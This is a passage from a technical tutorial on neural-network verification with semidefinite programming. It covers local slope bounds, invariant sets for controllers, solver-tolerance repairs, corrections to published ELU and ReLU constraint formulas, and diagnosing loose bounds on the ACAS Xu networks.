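In a system with several states, a decreasing energy-like function does not guarantee that trajectories stay where local constraints hold. Suppose the next state is (0.5x₁ + 2x₂, 0.5x₂) and the constraints behind this model hold only for |x₁| ≤ 1 and |x₂| ≤ 1. The function x₁² + 8x₂² falls at every step, but from (0, 1) the state moves to (2, 0.5), which is outside the box, so the proof no longer applies. The proof does cover every starting point with x₁² + 8x₂² ≤ 1, because that ellipse lies inside the box and no trajectory leaves the ellipse.

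There are two ways to remove the circularity, depending on whether the network runs once or in a loop.

If the network runs once on a known set of inputs, propagating bounds layer by layer, as described earlier, gives the intervals. For a box with centre c and half-widths d, the first layer's pre-activations lie within |W|d of Wc + b, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Each later interval depends only on earlier layers, so the calculation is not circular.

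The widths of the first layer's intervals depend on the shape of the input set. For a ball of radius δ, each interval has half-width δ times the Euclidean length of the corresponding row of W. Replacing the ball with the box around it can widen these intervals by a factor of up to √n, where n is the number of inputs.

Some local bounds don't require an input set. The outputs of a tanh layer always lie in [−1, 1], so if a neuron in the next layer has zero bias and weights whose absolute values sum to 2, its pre-activation satisfies |v| ≤ 2 and the sector [0.482, 1] holds for every network input. When the inputs to a tanh or sigmoid network are unbounded, only the first layer has to use the global interval.

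In a feedback loop, propagation covers only one pass through the network and does not show that the next state is still in the assumed box. An invariant set proved along with the certificate can show this. Hashemi and colleagues prove one in four steps for their controller with 64 ReLU neurons.

1. Assume that every state variable is at most ε in size.
2. Propagate this box through the controller to find each neuron's slope interval.
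3. Search for a matrix P such that xᵀPx never increases in one step from any state in the box.
4. Take the largest ellipse xᵀPx ≤ β inside the box, where β is the smallest value of ε²/(P⁻¹)ᵢᵢ over the state variables i.

No trajectory that starts in this ellipse leaves it, so the assumption in the first step holds for all time. Without control, the system's second state variable grows by a factor of 1.2 at each time step, so using the slope interval [0, 1] for every neuron would fail, as in the scalar loop. The local version works up to ε = 0.669, while the task allows states up to 5. Hashemi and colleagues choose the largest box for which step 3 succeeds, but this may not give the largest ellipse, because P may describe a long, thin ellipse that fits poorly in the box.

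### Both inputs must lie in the region

An incremental constraint compares two inputs, so a local one requires both to be in the region. On [−1, 1], the slope of tanh is at least 0.419, but the chord from v = 1 to v = 5 has a slope of only 0.06, so this lower bound does not hold if one input may lie outside the interval.

The slope bounds must also account for every point between the two values of v. If v lies in either [−3, −2] or [2, 3], the derivative of tanh is at most 0.071 on both intervals, but the chord from −2 to 2 has a slope of 0.482. The correct slope bounds are those for [−3, 3]. The whole-layer lemma in Hashemi and colleagues allows any set of pre-activations and would fail here, but their algorithm avoids the problem because it uses boxes.

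If one of the inputs is a fixed image, only chords from that image's values matter, and sectors centred on those values can be narrower.

If a local Lipschitz bound L holds only within a distance δ of an image, the guaranteed safe distance is the smaller of δ and m/(√2 L), the value from the section on Lipschitz bounds, because the Lipschitz constant may be larger beyond δ.

### Local slope bounds in deep networks

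*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* combines interval propagation with the Lipschitz calculation. For a ball of inputs with radius δ, it repeats five steps at every hidden layer.

1. Compute the layer's pre-activations for the input at the centre of the ball.
2. Bound the Lipschitz constant from the network's input to each neuron. The square of this bound is a diagonal entry of WᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹Wᵢᵀ, a matrix that the recursion uses anyway.
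3. Extend each central value by δ times this bound in both directions.
4. Find the smallest and largest slope of the activation on the resulting interval.
5. Choose the layer's multipliers with these slopes and compute Mᵢ for the next layer.

In the first layer, M₀ is the identity, so the neuron bounds depend only on the weights and the process starts without any assumption about slopes.

If the multipliers are free, a narrower slope interval never gives a worse bound. For an interval [α, 1] with α between 0 and 1, this follows from the identity

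(1 − α)Δw(Δv − Δw) = (Δw − αΔv)(Δv − Δw) + α(Δv − Δw)².

Anything that can be proved using the constraint for [0, 1] with multiplier λ can also be proved using the constraint for the narrower interval [α, 1] with multiplier λ/(1 − α). The paper's own proof omits this necessary change of multiplier. For a single neuron, the interval [0, 1] with multiplier 2 gives a Lipschitz bound of 1. The interval [½, 1] with the same multiplier gives a looser bound of 1.118, and it needs multiplier 4 to recover the bound of 1.

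The layer-by-layer method does not optimise all the multipliers together, so better slopes can occasionally make its result worse. The paper tested the method on 20 random ReLU networks with five inputs and 5 to 25 layers, over a ball of radius 1. The most accurate local variant gave a smaller bound than ECLipsE, its global counterpart, in 17 cases. It gave a smaller bound than global LipSDP, which optimises all the multipliers together, in only 9. With 15 layers of 10 neurons, the local bound was 35.0, while ECLipsE gave 28.3 and LipSDP 8.3. All three bounds are valid on the ball, so a user can take the smallest.

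The local variant gave a smaller bound than ECLipsE on all 20 larger ELU networks, which had 30 to 70 layers. In 12 of them, the local bound was below 0.01 and often millions of times smaller than the global one. In the other eight, it was between 1.3 and 14 times smaller. LipSDP, applied to pieces of ten layers, gave a smaller bound than the local variant in five of the 20. For the network with 40 layers of 100 neurons, the local bound was 8.6 million times smaller than LipSDP's, slightly less than the "more than 10⁷" in the paper's text. These results are sound only if the code uses the general slope rule and not the faulty formula printed for ELU.

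The unevenness probably comes from feedback between the bounds and the slopes. A small bound in the early layers gives narrow intervals, which give narrow slope ranges and a smaller bound in the next layer. If the early bounds are too large, the intervals widen with depth and the slope ranges widen back to the global range. An experiment with leaky ReLU networks of 128 neurons per layer shows the change from one case to the other. The table gives the Lipschitz bound from the most accurate variant.

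| Radius of the ball | 5 layers | 30 layers | 60 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 1.8 × 10⁶ | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1 | 9.18 | 9.4 × 10⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1/5 | 1.61 | 8.5 × 10⁴ | 9.3 × 10¹¹ |
| 1/25 | 0.946 | 0.0090 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1/125 | 0.304 | 0.0021 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1/625 | 0.235 | 0.0022 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1/3,125 | 0.235 | 0.0015 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Size of the gradient at the centre | 0.235 | 0.0015 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

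With 60 layers, shrinking the radius from 1/5 to 1/25 lowers the bound by 16 orders of magnitude. In the smallest balls, the bounds match the gradient at the centre, as happens when every neuron has a fixed sign and the network is affine on the ball. With 30 layers, the bound rises slightly as the radius shrinks from 1/125 to 1/625. The bound for the larger ball is also valid on the smaller one, so it can replace the higher value.

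The fastest variant's bound doesn't reach the gradient. With five layers it stops at 10.3, because the variant replaces each neuron's lower slope with 0 and so doesn't use the fact that an active neuron has slope exactly 1.

For a handwritten-digit classifier with three hidden layers, the middle variant gave nearly the same bound, 78.7, for every sampled image at radius 1/2. The bound was still about 72 at radius 1/16 and fell to about 17 at 1/256. For a second network, trained to have small gradients, the local bounds certified a distance that was on average 6.14 times as large as the one certified by the product of norms. This comparison overstates the value of local information, because a global SDP bound would also have improved on the product of norms.

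### Arguments for each choice

Global constraints have the advantage when a bound will be reused for many inputs. One global Lipschitz bound applies to every image, so certifying a new image requires only the network's scores for it. A local bound has to be recomputed for each region. For a network with 60 layers of 100 neurons, the most accurate variant of *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* took 1,109 seconds per region, so 1,000 images with one region each would take about 13 days. ECLipsE's global bound took 550 seconds and only has to be computed once.

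Training also favours them, because the slope interval [0, 1] of a ReLU or tanh stays valid whatever the weights become. Local intervals depend on the weights and change with every training step. Biazetto and colleagues point out that this coupling makes the joint search for a controller and its certificate non-convex. They apply the loop transformation from the section on GELU, which moves the local limits into a transformed weight matrix, but the original weights still enter that matrix nonlinearly. (Their sector inequality for a whole layer has its sign reversed; the matrix form printed below it is correct.)

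They accept this difficulty because their system, a reaction–diffusion process, is unstable without control, and the global sector for tanh includes the case where the controller's output is zero, as in the scalar loop. They therefore assume a box of states, propagate it through the controller by interval arithmetic and maximise the region from which the system provably settles.

For a fixed set of inputs, local constraints are usually worth the extra computation if the set is small. Hashemi and colleagues found that in random tanh networks the local Lipschitz bound approaches the global one as the input box grows, so local constraints tighten the bound little on a large box. Constraints fitted on a wide but bounded domain, such as those for tanh on [−20, 20], fall between local and global constraints. They can be reused for many networks, and a quick interval calculation is enough to confirm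 that each network's activation inputs stay within the domain.

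## Checking the constraints and finding what loosens a bound

A false constraint often makes a bound look better because it excludes values that the network can produce, so it is best to check that the constraints are valid before trying to tighten the bound.

### A checklist for validity

1. Derive the slope interval from the smallest and largest values of the derivative, including the slopes on both sides of any kink.
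2. Evaluate the inequality at sample points, with extra points near kinks, at the ends of the interval and where the derivative is extreme. For an incremental constraint, include pairs of neighbouring points, whose chords have the most extreme slopes.
3. Run the network on random inputs and put its values into the assembled constraint matrix. Try several permitted sets of multipliers, with some negative ones for equalities. A negative result reveals a wrong block or a misplaced bias.
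4. Prove the inequality for every point.
5. Check the solver's multipliers in exact arithmetic.

For smooth functions, the first step uses the mean value theorem. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas use the same theorem to derive local slope bounds in *An Introduction to Neural Network Analysis via Semidefinite Programming*. The step also works across a kink, because the slope of a chord that crosses the kink is a weighted average of the slopes on the two sides.

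A check on sampled points can miss a small error. On [−1, 1], the slope of tanh falls to just below 0.42, so the slope interval [0.43, 1] is false. On a grid with spacing 0.05, the flattest chord has slope 0.436, so the false interval passes. With spacing 0.01, the flattest chord has slope 0.423, so the interval fails.

The proof in step 4 is sometimes short enough to write by hand. Take the sector [0.2, 1] for saturation on |v| ≤ 5, which requires (w − v/5)(v − w) ≥ 0. Between −1 and 1, w = v and the left side is zero. Between 1 and 5, w = 1 and the left side is

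(1 − v/5)(v − 1) = (1/5)(v − 1)(5 − v),

a positive multiple of the interval constraint. The remaining piece follows by symmetry. This is a sum-of-squares proof in which every multiplier is a constant.

An SMT solver or a proof assistant can check longer inequalities. An SMT solver decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution, so it can search for a point on the graph that violates the inequality. Showing that no such point exists proves the inequality. A proof assistant accepts a proof only after checking each step. Khalife and colleagues verified their saturation constraints with sums of squares and SMT solvers, and again in the proof assistant Rocq. Saturation suits all these tools because each piece of its graph is a straight line. Tanh first needs a polynomial enclosure with a proven error, as in the fitting method described earlier.

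### Rounding and solver tolerance

An SDP solver stops when the constraints hold to within a small tolerance, so the matrix it returns may have a slightly positive eigenvalue. If it does, the LMI fails and the multipliers do not yet prove the bound.

The earlier proof that w² ≤ v² in the sector [0, 1] leaves no room for this, because it works only for λ = 1. If a solver returns λ = 1.000001, the matrix is no longer negative semidefinite. The remedy is to claim slightly less. For w² ≤ 1.01v², the matrix becomes

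[−1.01, λ; λ, 1 − 2λ],

and every λ from 0.91 to 1.11 gives a valid proof. The bound on |w|/|v| rises only from 1 to 1.005.

The same approach works for large programs. After minimising a bound, we can raise it slightly, fix it, and solve for multipliers that satisfy the LMI with a margin. We then set any negative multiplier of an inequality to zero, rebuild the matrix from the rounded numbers, and verify its sign with rational or interval arithmetic.

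If a small positive eigenvalue η remains, the proof can still be corrected when the set of inputs is bounded. Let z contain the network's values and the constant 1, as before. For the claim that an output y is at most b, the weighted sum gives y ≤ b + η‖z‖². If z has 1,000 entries, each at most 10 in absolute value, then ‖z‖² ≤ 100,000. With η = 10⁻⁷, adding 0.01 to b repairs the proof. A convergence proof needs a strict decrease, so it should include a margin from the start.

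These corrections cover only the solver's arithmetic. A deployed network also rounds its own calculations, so its outputs differ slightly from those in the proof. Khalife and colleagues point out that SMT-based verification can account for such errors. Without such verification, the safety margin should be larger than a separate estimate of the network's rounding error.

### Two published formulas to correct

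Errors in published constants can survive for years because they do no harm in the usual cases. For negative v, ELU equals a(e^v − 1), where a is a parameter. Fazlyab and colleagues list it as slope-restricted and sector-bounded in [0, 1] for every a > 0. But its derivative for negative v is ae^v, which approaches a as v approaches zero. The correct interval is

[0, max(a, 1)]

for both the slope and the sector. The published interval is correct for the common choice a = 1 and for smaller values, and false for larger ones.

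For a = 2, the sector [0, 1] leads to a false proof of stability. If a loop updates its state x to −0.9·ELU(x), the sector implies that |x| shrinks by at least a tenth at each step. But a state of −0.1 goes to 0.171 and then to −0.154, so the loop moves away from zero. The same problem affects SELU, a scaled version of ELU with fixed constants, whose slope just below zero is about 1.7581.

The list also gives a wider interval than necessary for softmax, which turns a vector of scores into probabilities. It gives [0, 1], but [0, 1/2] is valid because the largest eigenvalue of softmax's derivative matrix never exceeds 1/2. An interval that is too wide only loosens the bound, but one that is too narrow, such as [0, 1] for GELU, can invalidate it.

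The second correction concerns the local ReLU lemma in the preprint of the same paper, whose misprint came up in the section on local constraints. The correct block follows from the equation for a single neuron,

(wᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(wᵢ − βᵢvᵢ) = 0.

Here αᵢ and βᵢ are both 1 for a neuron that is always active, both 0 for one that is always inactive, and 0 and 1 if the sign is unknown. Multiplying by −2λᵢ gives

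−2αᵢβᵢλᵢvᵢ² + 2(αᵢ + βᵢ)λᵢvᵢwᵢ − 2λᵢwᵢ² = 0.

The coefficient of wᵢ² is −2λᵢ. The chord constraints between neurons contribute −2T, where T is the matrix of their multipliers, so the lower-right block for w is

−2(diag(λ) + T).

The local lemma is printed with only −2T, but the same paper's global lemma has the full block. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* has the corresponding diagonal term, and *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* also gives the full global block, with the opposite sign convention. Anyone copying the local matrix from the journal version of Fazlyab and colleagues' paper should first check it against this derivation.

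The omission can make a program certify anything. Consider a neuron that is always active, with v and w between 1 and 2. For λ = −1, the printed matrix gives 2v² − 4vw ≥ 0. Add the two interval constraints with multipliers 4 and 2, and the equality w − v = 0 with multiplier 3:

2v² − 4vw + 4(v − 1)(2 − v) + 2(w − 1)(2 − w) + 3(w − v) = −2(v + w)² + 9(v + w) − 12.

The right side is at most −1.875, although every term on the left is supposed to be non-negative. This contradiction lets the program certify arbitrarily small upper bounds on the network's output. In step 3 of the checklist, the first negative λ tested reveals the error.

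### Measuring the gap

Once the constraints pass these checks, sample outputs can show how loose the bound might be. The output at any permitted input is a lower bound on the maximum output, so the computed bound is loose by at most the gap between the two. Random sampling is the simplest way to look for a high output, but an attack usually finds a higher one. The projected gradient method that Fazlyab and colleagues describe takes a small step in a direction that increases the output, returns the input to the nearest permitted point, and repeats. It may stop at a local maximum, so trying several starting points helps. For a Lipschitz bound, the size of the output change divided by the size of the input change, for any pair of inputs, is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

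If a lower bound exceeds the certified upper bound by more than rounding can explain, a constraint or the code is wrong. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 2), the program with the invalid cross-neuron constraint gives a Lipschitz bound of 0, which is disproved by any pair of inputs with different outputs.

If the attack finds a violation of the required property, the network is unsafe and tighter constraints cannot help. If the upper bound already meets the requirement, it does not need tightening. A diagnosis is needed only when the attack finds no violation and the upper bound does not meet the requirement.

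The gap comes from both the looseness of the relaxation and the weakness of the attack. An exact solver can separate the two on a smaller version of the problem. For random networks with one hidden layer, Fazlyab and colleagues found an average exact maximum of 1.07, while their SDP gave 1.12 (5% too high) and linear programming gave 1.81 (69% too high). With two layers, the average bounds given in the first section are 24% and 274% too high. If a small version of a network shows a similar gap, the relaxation is probably the main cause.

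### Reading the relaxed solution

An optimal solution of the relaxed problem helps to locate what makes the bound loose. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* explains that the multiplier program of Fazlyab and colleagues is the dual of this relaxed problem, a lifted program with variables for v, w and their products. Solvers usually return solutions to both programs. The bound is exact if and only if some optimal lifted matrix has rank one, meaning that its product variables equal the actual products. Interior-point solvers tend to return an optimal matrix of high rank, so a returned matrix with rank above one does not prove that the bound is loose.

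The first step is to compare each neuron's w with φ(v). If they agree for every neuron and the program includes the equations v = Wx + b, the network can actually produce the solution, so a bound on a linear function of the outputs is exact. If such a bound is loose, at least one neuron's point (v, w) must lie off the graph of φ, but that neuron's own constraint need not be the cause. An SDP solution can be an average of several points, and the average of two points on a curve usually lies off the curve. For a ReLU on [−1, 1], for example, (0, ½) is the average of (−1, 0) and (1, 1).

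A more useful test is whether (v, w) lies in the smallest convex region containing the graph on the neuron's interval.

| Relaxed solution | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| (v, w) lies outside the convex region | The neuron's scalar constraints |
| Each (v, w) is on the graph or an average of points on it, but a known relation between neurons fails | Missing coupling |
| The averaged points are at the ends of an interval, where no sampled input comes close | Intervals that are too wide |

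The first case occurs with the usual ReLU constraints on the interval [−4, 0], which permit w = 0.5 at v = −1. The neuron is always inactive there, so substituting w = 0 removes the error. If the interval from l to u crosses zero, the tutorial by Fazlyab and colleagues suggests three constraints that use the triangle's upper edge t = u(v − l)/(u − l):

w(w − v) = 0, w(w − t) ≤ 0, (w − v)(w − t) ≤ 0.

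For l = −1 and u = 4, the usual constraints permit w = 1 at v = 0. In the lifted program, these three lower the upper limit on w at that point to 0.8. The triangle relaxation gives the same limit, which is the lowest that any convex description of one neuron can achieve.

In the earlier example with ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the bound is loose because a constraint coupling the two neurons is missing. At the loose optimum, each neuron's input-output point is off the ReLU graph but inside its triangle, so further convex constraints on single neurons cannot exclude that solution, but the product constraint between the two neurons does. In an incremental program, each neuron's (Δv, Δw) can be possible on its own while no pair of inputs produces them all together, as with ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

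The lifted value of (v − l)(u − v) tests for the third case. If it is zero, the solution averages only the two ends of the interval. The interval constraint's multiplier is the rate at which the bound initially falls as that constraint tightens, so it makes sense to start with the neurons that have the largest multipliers, after allowing for differences in scale.

Wide intervals can themselves result from ignoring the coupling between neurons in earlier layers. Suppose two neurons both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next neuron receives their difference. Its input is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] because it treats the two outputs as independent.

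If the current optimal solution already satisfies a candidate constraint, adding that constraint leaves the bound unchanged, because the solution remains feasible. Checking this only requires substituting the solution's lifted values into the constraint, not solving another SDP. Adding a constraint that the current solution violates can also leave the bound unchanged, if another optimal solution satisfies it.

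This test can save much work when coupling neurons, because there are many pairs to try. Fazlyab and colleagues found that most pairwise chord constraints were redundant. Constraints between neurons in the same layer did not tighten their bounds, but constraints between neurons in different layers were very effective. They left open how to identify the useful pairs in advance. Their result applies to chord constraints in their test networks. Separate product constraints can still help within a layer, as the two-neuron example shows.

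### Coupling and intervals on the ACAS Xu networks

Khalife and colleagues tested both remedies on ACAS Xu, a standard set of ReLU networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with six hidden layers and five outputs. They computed upper and lower bounds on every output over one set of inputs, then averaged the widths of the resulting intervals over the networks.

| Constraints in the SDP | Width, first output | Solver time per bound |
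|---|---|---|
| Exact scalar ReLU constraints | 182.2 | 8.3 s |
| Coupling added in blocks of up to ten neurons | 128.2 | 239 s |
| Coupling and tighter intervals | 93.1 | 258 s, without the interval step |

Coupling reduced the width by 30% and took 29 times as long. Tighter intervals reduced it by a further 27%. The ratios were nearly the same for the other four outputs.

The coupling in each block uses the complementarity and product families from the section on ReLU. For ten neurons, these families need one copositive matrix instead of the 1,024 that the complete set needs. The blocks include only neurons whose sign is unknown, and a block may span several layers.

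To tighten the intervals, Khalife and colleagues first solve SDPs that bound a layer's outputs in chosen directions, including each neuron's own output and the 25 directions that the next weight matrix stretches most. The bounds define a polytope, and linear programs over it give the next layer's intervals. These intervals were narrower than those from interval arithmetic by an average of 39% in the fifth hidden layer and 62% in the sixth. Adding directions for sums and differences of pairs of neurons increased the reduction in the deepest layer to between 96% and 98%, so most of the width that interval arithmetic gave there came from impossible combinations of values.

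The interval step also takes substantial time. In the sixth layer, each bound took 14.2 seconds on average, so computing two bounds for each of the 50 neurons would take about 24 minutes of solver time, or less if some neurons have a fixed sign. But the problems within a layer can run in parallel, and the same intervals can be used for all ten output bounds.

The ablation does not include tighter intervals without coupling, so it cannot show which of the two would have helped more on its own. It also leaves out the triangle's upper edge, a scalar constraint that takes little compute and might have reduced the first width.

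α-CROWN gave a width of 373.3, twice that of the simplest SDP, but took only 3.1 seconds for a whole network. Ten bounds take about 83 seconds with the scalar SDP and 40 minutes with coupling. When Khalife and colleagues gave α-CROWN their tighter neuron bounds, its intervals became about 33% narrower. For the first output that would be roughly 250, still wider than the simplest SDP's 182.2, so intervals explain only part of α-CROWN's looseness.

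The extra precision is not always necessary. One of the benchmark's properties requires the first output to stay at or below 1,500. If a certified interval is 373.3 wide and one sampled output is below 1,126, the upper end of the interval is below 1,500 and the property holds.

### Which constraint to add next

The following order puts cheap remedies first. After each change, solve the program again and stop as soon as the bound meets the requirement.

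1. Substitute w = v or w = 0 for every ReLU neuron of fixed sign. This makes the program smaller as well as tighter.
2. If a neuron's (v, w) lies outside the convex region, add a scalar constraint that excludes it, such as the triangle's upper edge for ReLU or a sector fitted to the interval for tanh. Each one adds a single multiplier.
3. If the solution relies on the ends of intervals that sampled inputs never approach, tighten those intervals, beginning with the largest multipliers. This is most worthwhile when many output bounds share one set of inputs.
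4. If a relation between neurons fails, add the most strongly violated products or chord constraints, then small blocks. For a single output bound with moderately wide intervals, this may be cheaper than step 3.
5. If the solution satisfies every affordable candidate, split the input set and certify each part separately. The intervals already computed remain valid on every part, and recomputing them there can fix the sign of more neurons.
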